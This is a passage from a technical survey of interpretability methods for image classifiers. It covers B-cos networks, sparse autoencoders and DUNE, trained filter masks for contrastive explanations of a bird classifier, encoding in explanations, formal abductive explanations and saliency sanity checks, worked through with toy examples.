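A B-cos layer has no bias, and for a given image it acts as a matrix whose entries depend on that image. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix $\tilde W(x)$, and the logits are exactly $\tilde W(x)\,x$. Each logit is therefore a sum of contributions from the pixels. A ReLU network can be rewritten similarly, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that the resulting weights for a given image do not generally indicate how well anything matches.

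Even in a network designed to be explained, a pixel's exact share of the output can differ from the drop in output when that pixel is masked, because masking it changes the matrix. With $B = 2$, equal weights on two pixels, and a value of 1 for each, the output is 1.41 and each pixel's share is 0.71. Masking one pixel reduces the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.91.

The pixel maps can also contain distracting patterns. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces a grid in them to filters that move several positions at a time and so sample the image unevenly. The grid is part of the network's computation, so a faithful map has to show it. Removing it requires changing how the network reduces the size of its feature maps.

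### Splitting filters with several meanings

Many filters are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and violins, and better alignment does not ensure otherwise. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes superposition as a leading explanation, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. A single name for a polysemantic filter is wrong much of the time, and its top ten patches may show only one of its meanings.

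*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits such a filter by dividing its weights among several new ones, but the method needs labelled concepts. Sparse autoencoders, which the residual replacement study used on vision transformers, need no labels. A standard version turns a layer's activations $h$ into features $z$ and minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

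where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from those features. Raising $\lambda$ makes the features sparser but the reconstruction worse.

The method also works on convolutional networks. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds features spread across several layers of InceptionV1, which searching one layer at a time would miss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a dictionary of 16,384 features, 16 of them active at once, on a ResNet-18. It scores each feature by how many of the images that activate it most belong to the same class, and finds that giving single-meaning features more weight in the loss raises this score. However, a feature that responds only to wheels would score low despite having a single meaning, because wheels occur in many classes.

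In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) measured what the dictionaries lose by replacing the activations in the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision transformer, with each method's reconstruction. The coherence score measures how similar a feature's top examples are to one another.

| Representation | Coherence | Share of variation reproduced | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
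| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100% | 84.3% |

A dictionary does not always improve coherence, since two of the autoencoders produced less coherent features than the original units. The autoencoders that did improve it lost some accuracy, so an explanation based on their features describes a slightly different model.

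DUNE avoids this loss by dividing each unit's incoming weights. It collects the unit's strongest activations and works out how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to them. It then clusters these contribution patterns and creates a subunit for each cluster. A weight that matters mainly to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the remaining weights equally.

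For example, suppose a unit has weights of 2 for fur, 3 for strings and 1 for edges. The dog subunit has weights of 2 for fur and 0.5 for edges, and the violin subunit has weights of 3 for strings and 0.5 for edges. If an image gives inputs of 4 for fur, 0 for strings and 2 for edges, the subunits output 9 and 1, and the original unit outputs 10.

Any division of the weights, even a random one, would add up to the original, so the perfect reconstruction in the table is not evidence that the subunits are meaningful. The coherence score is better evidence, and so is an experiment on a model that writes captions. When Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that supported the answer "yes" to "Is there a cake?", the caption no longer mentioned the cake. Across many images, suppressing subunits kept more of the other objects in the captions than suppressing original units or autoencoder features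 did.

DUNE so far handles only linear layers and one-by-one convolutions, which leaves out the three-by-three filters in VGG-16. It also treats each unit separately, so several subunits may represent the same thing. Its results were fairly stable, however. Subunits from three runs on the same data had an average similarity of 91.7%, compared with 86.9% for the archetypal autoencoder, which was designed for stability. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that this autoencoder separates a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws.

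A new feature still needs a name, and most researchers find one from its top images, with the problems described above. Even a high interpretability score may reveal little about what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores can be about as high for language models with random weights as for trained ones. A dictionary for an image classifier should therefore score higher than one built from the same network with random weights. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* avoids top images. It gives the vision model a blank white image, switches on one feature, and prompts the attached language model to describe the image. The description then depends on the feature's effect rather than on the content of particular photographs.

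*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) combines a sparse dictionary with a B-cos network. The dictionary sits between two layers and passes on only its reconstruction, so the image affects the logits only through the dictionary's features. Because the later layers are B-cos layers, each feature's contribution to a logit can be computed exactly. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the logit. Each pixel's contribution to a feature's activation can also be computed exactly, so no separate method is needed to show where the feature occurs.

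Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% in every network tested. The consistency score uses DINOv2 to compare the image regions behind each feature's activations, then subtracts the score for random regions. It was 0.09 for the B-cos network's own filters and 0.37 for the dictionary's features. In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated the features as easier to interpret.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then deleted features in order of their share. The logit and the overall accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the features by older importance scores. In an early layer, deleting just a few features made accuracy collapse, because those features contributed to every decision. The advantage remained when they kept those features, so it did not depend on them alone.

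They also examined a photograph of a basketball game that the model classified as volleyball. Features for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, and one other feature contributed only to volleyball. Unlike the tags on the mortarboard photograph, these contributions are part of the calculation that produced the label. But that calculation is the combined model's, and the original B-cos network might classify some photographs differently.

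## Masking filters to find what separates two classes

Knowing what each filter responds to does not explain why a network chose one class over another. A filter for black feathers may be very active on a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, but bronzed cowbirds are black too. In *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025; journal version 2022) change the filters' outputs to look for two small sets of filters for each image. The "minimum correct" filters keep the predicted class when every other filter outputs zero. The "minimum incorrect" filters are those whose activations would have to be higher for the network to choose some other class.

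### Two trained layers on top of a frozen network

Their classifier is a VGG-16 trained on photographs of 200 bird species. It averages each of the 512 maps in its last convolutional layer into one number, and a single output layer turns those 512 numbers into logits. The method works only on these 512 averages, which we call $g$, whereas the gates in Distillation Guided Routing covered every layer.

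To find the minimum correct filters, Tariq and colleagues add one small layer that reads $g$ and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each filter. Values below 0.5 become zero, and after training the rest become 1. This gives a mask $m$, and the output layer receives $m \odot g$ in place of $g$. Training adjusts only the new layer and leaves the classifier as it was. If $W_{k,c}$ is the weight from filter $k$ to class $c$, and $p_c$ the probability of that class, the loss is

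$$L_{MC} = -\log p_c(m \odot g) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k m_k \;-\; \sum_k \left| m_k\, g_k\, W_{k,c} \right|$$

The first term keeps the class, the second keeps the mask small, and the third rewards filters that add a lot to the class's logit. (The printed equations contain one minus sign too many, which would penalise those filters. The term moved in the intended direction during training, so this is probably a misprint.)

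The weight $\lambda$ affects which filters survive, as in the toy blackbird classifier. The filter activations for its photograph are 4 for red patch, 3 for eye, 2 for branch and 0 for blue tinge.

| Filters kept | Blackbird's lead | Loss, λ = 2 | Loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red patch | 4.0 | −1.98 | −2.98 |
| red patch, eye | 3.7 | −1.48 | −3.48 |
| red patch, eye, branch | 3.3 | 0.54 | −2.46 |
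| none | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With $\lambda = 2$ the best mask keeps only the red patch, which is enough to give the label. Masking the red patch and keeping the rest gives cowbird, by 2.2 to 1.5. With $\lambda = 1$ the best mask also keeps the eye, even though the eye favours cowbird. The third term rewards a large blackbird logit, so it selects for evidence of blackbird more than for evidence that separates blackbird from cowbird.

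For the minimum incorrect filters, a second small layer outputs an increase $\delta_k \ge 0$ for each filter, which the method adds to $g$. With $c'$ as the other class, the loss is

$$L_{MI} = -\log p_{c'}(g + \delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k \delta_k$$

In the toy classifier, blackbird leads by 3.3 and each unit of blue tinge reduces the lead by 1.5, so the label flips once blue tinge rises above 2.2. The branch filter would have to rise by 16.5, or the eye filter by 33, to have the same effect, so raising blue tinge incurs the smallest penalty.

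However, minimising this loss doesn't find the smallest increase that changes the label. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used for the birds, the toy loss is lowest when blue tinge is 1.74, where blackbird still has a probability of 67%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at 3.96, well past the point where the label changes. These exact values don't apply to a real network, whose weights have a different scale, but anyone who wants the smallest change would have to check the label and trim the increase afterwards.

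### What masking did to the bird classifier

For a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, the mask kept 13 of the 512 filters, and the network's confidence fell from 99.9% to 99.8%. The most active of the 13 responded to the red spot on the wing and to the belly.

Tariq and colleagues then tested whether the network needs such filters. They collected the minimum correct filters from all the test images of a class, masked them all, and measured recall, the share of the class's images that the network still labelled correctly. As a control, they masked 40 randomly chosen filters. The full network's accuracy over all species was 69.5%.

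| Class | Recall, full network | Recall, class's filters masked | Recall, random filters masked | Accuracy on all species, class's filters masked | Class's filters masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |
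| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |

This is the best evidence in the paper because it leaves the other filters unchanged and measures the loss in accuracy. The test set has only 30 red-winged blackbirds, so the drop from 93.3% to 30.0% means 9 correct images instead of 28, but that is still far too large a change to put down to chance. The control doesn't remove the same number of filters as the test in each row, but for blackbirds it removes more, so the number removed can't explain the result.

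Random filters are a weak baseline here too. Masking the 31 filters most active on blackbirds would have been a harder test for the trained layer. The paper also calls the random mask's effect negligible, which is hard to justify for the myrtle warbler, where 4 of 16 correctly classified images became misclassified.

Tariq and colleagues also conclude that the filters represent features exclusive to the class, but the accuracy figures suggest that the same 31 filters help to classify other species too. A fall of 1.9 points over 5,794 test images is about 110 images. Only 19 of those show red-winged blackbirds, and the other 90 or so show other species.

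The researchers checked the minimum incorrect filters by editing the photograph. For "bronzed cowbird", the trained layer had raised the activations of filters that responded to a red eye and a bluish tinge on the wing. Recolouring the eye alone did not change the predicted label. Painting a bluish patch on the wing made the network choose cowbird with 53% probability, and both edits together raised this to 82%. The network had misclassified another photograph, of a blackbird with an orange wing spot, as a myrtle warbler with 92% confidence. The most active of its minimum correct filters responded to branches in the background. Changing the spot from orange to red gave the right label with 96% confidence.

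These edits test the human descriptions of the filters, which few of the studies above tested. They show that the network responds to blue wings and red spots as the explanation predicts. But only a few photographs were edited, and there was no control, such as a green patch on the wing or a blue one on the background. A painted patch also changes the activations of many filters at once. Recording the activations of the two named filters before and after the edit would have shown whether the label changed through them.

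Apart from a satisfaction survey, covered in a later section, the paper compares its explanations with annotations of the body parts that distinguish each pair of species. The highlighted regions contained 5% of those parts when the other class was chosen at random and 10% when it was the network's second choice. The corresponding figures for two heat-map methods were 2% to 3% and 7% to 8%. The annotations are poor, since they list only the eyes for the blackbird and the cowbird. Even good annotations would show where the species differ, which may not be where the network looks to tell them apart.

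### Drawing the changed activations

A list of raised filters is hard to picture, so Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025) turn it into an image in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*. They train a decoder to reconstruct the original picture from the activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer, minimising the average pixel difference between the picture and its reconstruction. Then they alter the activations with the trained layers described above and run the decoder again. If the classifier classifies a digit as 7 and the altered activations change the result to 9, the decoder produces an image resembling a 9.

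They tested this on handwritten digits and on small greyscale pictures of clothing, and compared it with four other methods:

| | FCVE, digits | FCVE, clothing | Best other method, digits | Best other method, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images as a group (FID) | 0.50 | 2.02 | 22.83 | 62.31 |
| Average pixel change from the original | 0.098 | 0.198 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Lower is better in both rows. Of the methods tested, FCVE produces by far the most realistic pictures, but also the ones furthest from the original image. This distance counts against them as explanations, since the aim was to show the smallest change that matters.

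The realism may come from the decoder. It has learned to draw only digits or clothes, so it may fill in a typical 9 even if the classifier doesn't rely on every stroke. When FCVE turned T-shirts into pullovers, the printed patterns disappeared. Khan and colleagues suggest that shape matters more than pattern for telling these classes apart, but the decoder might have lost the patterns anyway. Decoding the unaltered activations of the same T-shirts would distinguish between these explanations.

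Khan and colleagues rely on the earlier recall results as evidence of faithfulness. Those results came from masking minimum correct filters in a bird classifier, while most of the new pictures depend on raising minimum incorrect filters. A more direct test would pass each generated picture back through the classifier and check that it gets the intended label and that the filters the method raised have higher activations.

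### A mask that turns every bird into a blackbird

The recall test checked whether the filters are necessary for the decision. The paper's own figures show a more serious problem with the claim that a few filters are *sufficient*.

Tariq and colleagues train a separate mask layer for each class, and they train it on every image in the dataset, whatever the bird. The layer for red-winged blackbirds therefore learns to find, for a sparrow or a gull, a set of filters that makes the network answer "red-winged blackbird". On the test images it nearly always succeeded:

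| λ | Filters kept, on average | Test images labelled "red-winged blackbird" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 16.0 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 11.4 | 98.1% |

Red-winged blackbirds make up about 0.5% of these images. So when the mask keeps the label on a real blackbird, we learn very little, because it would have produced the same label on almost anything. (The answers do become less confident as the masks shrink. At $\lambda = 4$ the cross-entropy of 0.973 corresponds to a typical probability of about 38%.)

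The toy classifier shows how this can happen. A photograph of a cowbird has activations of 0.5 for red patch, 3 for eye, 2 for branch and 2 for blue tinge. The full classifier scores cowbird at 5.2 and blackbird at 2.0. If we keep only the red patch, blackbird scores 0.5 and cowbird scores 0, so the label becomes blackbird. The weak red-patch activation is enough to change the label because the mask has removed all the evidence against blackbird.

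Any photograph with a red-patch activation above zero would give the same result. Activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so a mask that keeps only filters whose weights favour one class will produce that class even from very weak evidence. The set $\{\text{red patch}\}$ meets the first section's definition of a sufficient set for the blackbird photograph, but the label then depends more on the classifier's weights than on the bird.

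Replacing the masked filters with average values is a more informative test. Suppose the averages are 3 for eye, 2 for branch and 1 for blue tinge. With only the red patch kept at its own value, blackbird leads by 1.8 on the blackbird photograph and trails by 1.7 on the cowbird, so the label now depends on whether the red patch is strong or faint. Averages have drawbacks, as Li and Janson showed, but here they keep some of the opposing evidence. A simpler control, used in the table above, is to apply the blackbird mask to other species and report how often the label becomes blackbird.

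### Explanations that encode the answer

A closely related failure can occur in methods that train one network to choose features for another. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods in which a selector looks at the whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor has to name the class from those pixels alone. When the two are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the class in its choice of pixels. With handwritten digits, for example, the selector could recognise a 3 and always pick the same pixel for it, and the predictor could learn to answer 3 whenever that pixel is picked, whatever its brightness.

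One such method, L2X, classified digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues then scored its selections with EVAL-X, a predictor that cannot learn the code because it is trained on randomly chosen pixels. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Their own method, REAL-X, which also trains its predictor on random selections, fell from 93.8% to 86.7% on the same test.

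They also prove that the code is optimal for the training objective. If the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features picks at most one feature per image.

This proof doesn't apply to Tariq and colleagues' method, because their classifier is frozen and can't learn a code. But it doesn't need to learn one, because its weights already link certain filters to certain classes, and the mask layer can exploit those links. The user also picks the mask layer for the class that the network predicted, so the predicted class is part of the explanation's input. Jethani and colleagues also warn that an unchanged model may behave unpredictably on masked inputs because it wasn't trained on any, and this warning applies directly to Tariq and colleagues' method.

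A selector can also leave out a feature that determined its choice. Jethani and colleagues built artificial data in which one number controls which of the other numbers determine the label. This controlling number matters for every sample, yet L2X picked it in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, because its choice of the other numbers already conveyed the same information. REAL-X picked it every time. The mask layer for birds can leave out such features too, because it reads all 512 activations, and a filter can therefore influence which filters stay without being one of them.

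Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if the selection of features still carries information about the label once you know the values shown. In the toy cowbird example, a red-patch value of 0.5 is slight evidence for a blackbird, but the selection of only the red patch is strong evidence for one. An explanation that doesn't encode contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it, so the reader can interpret it from the values shown alone.

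Puli and colleagues also prove that three existing scores, including EVAL-X, do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. EVAL-X detected L2X's one-pixel code because the code was extreme, but a good EVAL-X score doesn't rule out subtler encoding. They propose a score called STRIPE-X that ranks the explanations correctly, and use it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

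### Reading the answer off the last layer

For this VGG-16 there is a simpler option that needs no trained mask. Only a weighted sum lies between the averaged filters and the logits, so each filter's contribution to the lead of class $c$ over a rival $r$ is exactly

$$d_k = (W_{k,c} - W_{k,r})\, g_k$$

Any constant biases add a fixed amount to the lead. For the toy cowbird, the contributions to blackbird's lead are +0.5 from the red patch, −0.3 from the eye, −0.4 from the branch and −3 from the blue tinge. Like the mask, this list shows that the red patch favours blackbird, but it also shows that the other contributions, which total −3.7, outweigh it.

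Most of the problems that the trained layers were meant to solve can be solved with the same contributions. Masking filters in order, from the largest contribution down, until the lead is gone gives the smallest set that lets a given rival class win. In the toy blackbird example, the red-patch filter contributes 4, more than the lead of 3.3, so masking that one filter is enough. Repeating this for each of a bird species' 199 rivals and keeping the smallest set gives the fewest filters whose masking changes the label to any other class.

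The smallest total increase that makes another class score highest can also be calculated exactly. With two classes, the whole increase should go to the filter whose weight most favours the other class. In the toy case, that filter is blue tinge, and the increase is 3.3 / 1.5 = 2.2. With 200 classes, the target's score has to exceed that of every other class, so the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

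Finding the fewest filters to *keep* is harder with many classes, because the same set must make the chosen class outscore every rival class. A solver can still work directly from the filters' contributions.

Under the two-class formula, the best filter to raise when finding minimum incorrect filters depends only on the weights. It would be blue tinge for every blackbird photograph, and only the size of the increase would vary. We therefore learn what distinguishes the two classes in general, but little about the bird in any one photograph.

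Tariq and colleagues point out that their method could also work on earlier layers. A trained mask has more purpose there because the contributions are no longer a simple sum, but the mask could still produce the answer by itself.

### Ablation-CAM and Neuron Shapley

Two other methods also score filters by masking them, without training a mask. Ablation-CAM makes heat maps. It sets one filter's map to zero, measures what fraction of the class's logit is lost, and uses that fraction as the filter's weight when it adds the maps together. If $z_c$ is the logit and $z_c^{(k)}$ the logit with filter $k$ masked, the weight is

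$$w_k = \frac{z_c - z_c^{(k)}}{z_c}$$

Masking a filter measures the drop in the class score directly, so it doesn't depend on gradients, which Grad-CAM uses for the same purpose. When the last layer is linear, the drop equals the filter's activation times its weight for the class.

Neuron Shapley uses the Shapley value to score a filter by its contribution to the network's performance over many images. Tariq and colleagues cite its main finding, that removing a small number of critical filters greatly reduces a network's performance.

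Suppose the toy test set consists of the blackbird and cowbird photographs, and a tie counts as an error. The scores are then:

| Filter | Ablation-CAM weight for "blackbird" | Contribution to blackbird's lead | Neuron Shapley, accuracy on both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| red patch | 0.73 | +4.0 | 0.42 |
| eye | 0.27 | −0.3 | 0.17 |
| branch | 0 | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| blue tinge | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

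The first two columns of scores are for the blackbird photograph. Ablation-CAM gives the eye a positive weight because the eye adds 1.5 to the blackbird logit, and the method does not use the cowbird logit. A heat map that highlights the eye would mislead someone asking why the network preferred blackbird to cowbird.

The Shapley scores describe the classifier over the whole test set. Blue tinge gets 0.25 although masking it alone changes neither label, because the eye and branch together still outweigh the faint red on the cowbird. The eye and branch get their own scores mostly from serving as backups in this way. The scores are useful for deciding which filters a network could do without, but they don't explain a single decision.

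Four filters have 16 subsets, few enough to check by hand. With 512 filters, we have to estimate the Shapley values of accuracy by sampling. We don't need sampling if the last layer is linear and we divide up one image's lead instead of the accuracy. Each filter then adds the same amount regardless of which others are present, so its Shapley value is exactly its contribution $d_k$.

### Sets that come with a guarantee

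None of the scores above gives the guarantee described in the first section, that a set of filters determines the label whatever values the other filters take. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, call a set of features with this guarantee an abductive explanation. A contrastive example is a set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different label while all other features stay fixed. Their features are input pixels, but the definitions apply equally well to filters.

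An explanation is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. As with circuits, a minimal explanation may be larger than the minimum one, which is the smallest of all. The "minimum" filters of Tariq and colleagues may be neither minimal nor minimum, since their number depends on $\lambda$.

Explanations and contrastive examples have a duality like the one between faithful circuits and blocking sets. Every explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive example, because otherwise changing all the features in that example could flip the label while leaving the explanation unchanged.

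In the toy blackbird photograph, let each activation range from 0 to 4. Lowering the red patch to 0 flips the label, and so does raising blue tinge to 4. Changing the eye and branch, even together, can't flip it. So the minimal contrastive examples are $\{\text{red patch}\}$ and $\{\text{blue tinge}\}$. The only minimal explanation contains both filters, and it is the guaranteed set from the first section. The trained masks instead split the two, putting the red patch among the reasons for blackbird and blue tinge among the reasons for cowbird.

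For a whole network, each of these checks is NP-complete, and proving that an explanation is the smallest possible can take exponentially many of them. Bassan and Katz therefore run two searches in parallel. One frees features one at a time and keeps those that could change the label, which leads to a minimal explanation. The other looks for contrastive examples of one or two features and calculates how many features any explanation needs to cover them. If the first search ends with 7 features and the second shows that at least 5 are necessary, the explanation is at most 7/5 times the smallest possible size. They tested this on networks that classify digits and clothing. A linear last layer avoids the difficulty because the worst case for each filter is one end of its range.

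### Minimal sets of concepts

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026) applies these definitions to named concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". The researchers use CLIP, an image-and-text network like OpenCLIP, to turn captions about a concept into a direction in activation space. A linear map translates between another classifier's activations and CLIP's. To test a set of concepts, they erase all other concepts from the image's activations and check the label.

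The full definition of a sufficient set requires the label to stay the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. There are far too many combinations to test, so the researchers assume monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. They can then test a set with one run in which all the other concepts are erased. They report evidence that the assumption holds for their models.

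The toy cowbird shows how the quick test can go wrong. If we keep only the eye, cowbird wins by 0.3, so the quick test would accept the eye as sufficient. But if we also restore the red patch, blackbird wins by 0.2. Under the full definition, still using erasure, the minimal sufficient sets for "cowbird" are $\{\text{blue tinge}\}$ and $\{\text{eye}, \text{branch}\}$. The full definition also rejects the red patch as an explanation of "blackbird" on this photograph, because the combinations it covers include the original image, which the classifier labels cowbird.

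Real classifiers have many minimal sets. In one search, a VGG-19 that mistook satellite images of lakes for pasture had an average of about 10,200 sufficient sets per image. A mask or path that presents a single set therefore shows one of many possible answers. A few sets recur across images, though. In most of the cases studied, ten or fewer sets were enough for every image to have at least one that applied, and sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did.

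The results depend on how one erases a concept, much as the results of masking filters depend on the replacement value. For images that a ResNet-18 correctly labelled "car", one search found an average of 1,602 contrastive sets per image with one erasure method, 56 with another and 167 with a third. One of these methods first rebuilds the activations from a limited list of concepts. In VGG-19 networks, this step often changed the prediction before the method erased anything, and the researchers stopped using it on those networks.

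Some of the sets are strange. One of the five most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's correct labelling of ships combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea, and one for farmland was just "fairy". Poor translation into CLIP's space can't be the reason, since the classifier was CLIP itself, though the researchers suggest it may account for the less plausible explanations they found for VGG-19. The direction computed from captions about sausages may overlap with a feature that ships have, such as a long rounded shape. In that case, erasing "sausage" removes a useful feature that has been mislabelled.

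## Testing whether an explanation reflects the computation

The blackbird mask from the previous section kept the label "blackbird" on photographs of blackbirds, but it also produced that label on photographs of gulls and sparrows. Most of the explanations so far have passed some test, though often one that a wrong explanation could also pass. The best protection against this is to run several tests with different weaknesses.

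| Test | For a path | For a filter's meaning | For a mask that separates two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Select the path again; it should change | Name the random filters too; the trained ones should fit their names better | Train the mask again; it should keep different filters |
| Remove the selection, then everything else | The label should change, then survive | Removing the filter should hurt classes that show the pattern | The lead over the rival should vanish, then survive |
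| Compare with random choices | Use equal-sized sets | Shuffle the names among the filters | Use equal-sized sets, and run the mask on other classes |
| Change the removal value | Try zero, the mean and another image's value | The same | The same |
| Repeat | New seeds, new images | Check the name on new images | New seeds, new images |
| Remove pixels | Remove those the path depends on | Remove the pattern; the activation should fall | Remove what distinguishes the classes |
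| Plant a cue | The path should include filters for the cue | The name should match the cue | The mask should keep filters for the cue |

Because researchers developed several of these tests for heat maps, much of the evidence about how well the tests work comes from heat maps rather than sets of filters.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of this. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new heat map with the original. The other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of the labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its heat maps look like those of the network trained on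 the correct labels, they can't explain how images relate to classes.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. In its map of a test photograph, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces maps much like those of the methods that failed.

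A pass shows that the explanation depends on the weights. Unfortunately, noise passes too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$. For each patch it includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Independent noise has an expected covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. A "method" that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore score very well.

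A faithful map can also do badly on the randomisation test, because randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether trained or random. A correct map therefore leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation, so the two maps look alike. Skip connections preserve even more by copying activity past a layer. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

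The choice of test images can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one could both reasonably produce a map of the digit. They made images in which only part of the content determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed.

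Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the procedure. They randomise from the input up and average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the gap remained. Their other version doesn't compare maps at all. It measures how much the entropy $\xi$ of a map, a measure of its disorder, rises after all the weights become random:

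$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, no method was consistently best.

A path will almost always pass the simplest form of the test, which randomises the whole network. Filter 212 in a random network is unrelated to filter 212 in the trained one, so the two paths will overlap only by chance. Randomising only the layers above the path is more informative, because it leaves the path's filters as they were. If the selection hardly changes, it depends on the filters' activity rather than their effect on the output. Nguyen and Weller's tags, which depend only on activations, wouldn't change at all. That is fine for a description of what a filter responds to, but it would be a serious fault in an explanation of a label.

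### Removing the selection, and removing everything else

The first section defined sufficient and necessary sets by whether the label survives. Circuit researchers usually measure the output on a scale instead. Let $m$ be the output of interest, such as a logit, $G$ the full network, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the network with everything removed. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers alone, and the share that remains without it, are

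$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad f(G \setminus C) = \frac{m(G \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A circuit is complete if little of the model's behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. Suppose a logit is normally 10, and 2 with everything removed. It is 8 with only the circuit kept, and 9 with only the circuit removed. The circuit alone recovers 75% of the 8-point difference, but 87.5% remains without it. The circuit is therefore incomplete, because filters outside it can evidently produce the same behaviour.

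Neurons can also matter to a network but recover little of its output on their own. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests circuits built from raw neurons. In the standard transformer, the neurons chosen by a basic selection recovered 23.0% of the logit, slightly less than the 24.9% recovered by random neurons. But removing the selected neurons lowered the logit by 95.2%, compared with 81.0% for random ones.

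A circuit can also recover more than 100% of the full network's lead if the removed parts contained evidence against the class. In the toy blackbird classifier, the red patch alone gives a lead of 4.0 and the full network's lead is 3.3, so the patch recovers 121%. The residual replacement study caps such values at 100%, which gives a circuit that overshoots a perfect score. Counting the overshoot as an error would better measure how faithful the circuit is to the original network.

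### Random sets of the same size

Removing a large part of a network usually damages it, whichever part is removed. In the residual replacement study, random removals reduced the logit by 84.4% in CLIP and 90.1% in DINOv2, even more than in the standard transformer.

A good control set has the same number of filters in each layer as the selected set and about the same total activity. Otherwise many of its filters may be inactive on the image, and removing them would change nothing. Drawing many control sets helps rule out chance. If the selection were no better than random, removing it would do more damage than removing each of 99 control sets only about once in 100 tries.

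Comparing an explanation's filters with the most active filters is a harder test than comparing them with random ones, as it was for the gates and the bird masks earlier. Neither comparison detects a mask that itself encodes the class. That problem appears only when the mask is applied to images from other classes.

### States the network has never been in

Suppose two filters, $x$ and $y$, respond to wings and always have equal activations. A later neuron computes $\text{relu}(x - y)$, which is zero on every training image. These images therefore provide no information about the weight from this neuron to the cowbird logit, so the weight might stay at 2. If we mask $y$ on a photograph where both filters are at 3, the neuron outputs 3 and adds 6 to the cowbird logit. The label may change, but only because masking turned on a connection that had been inactive on every photograph.

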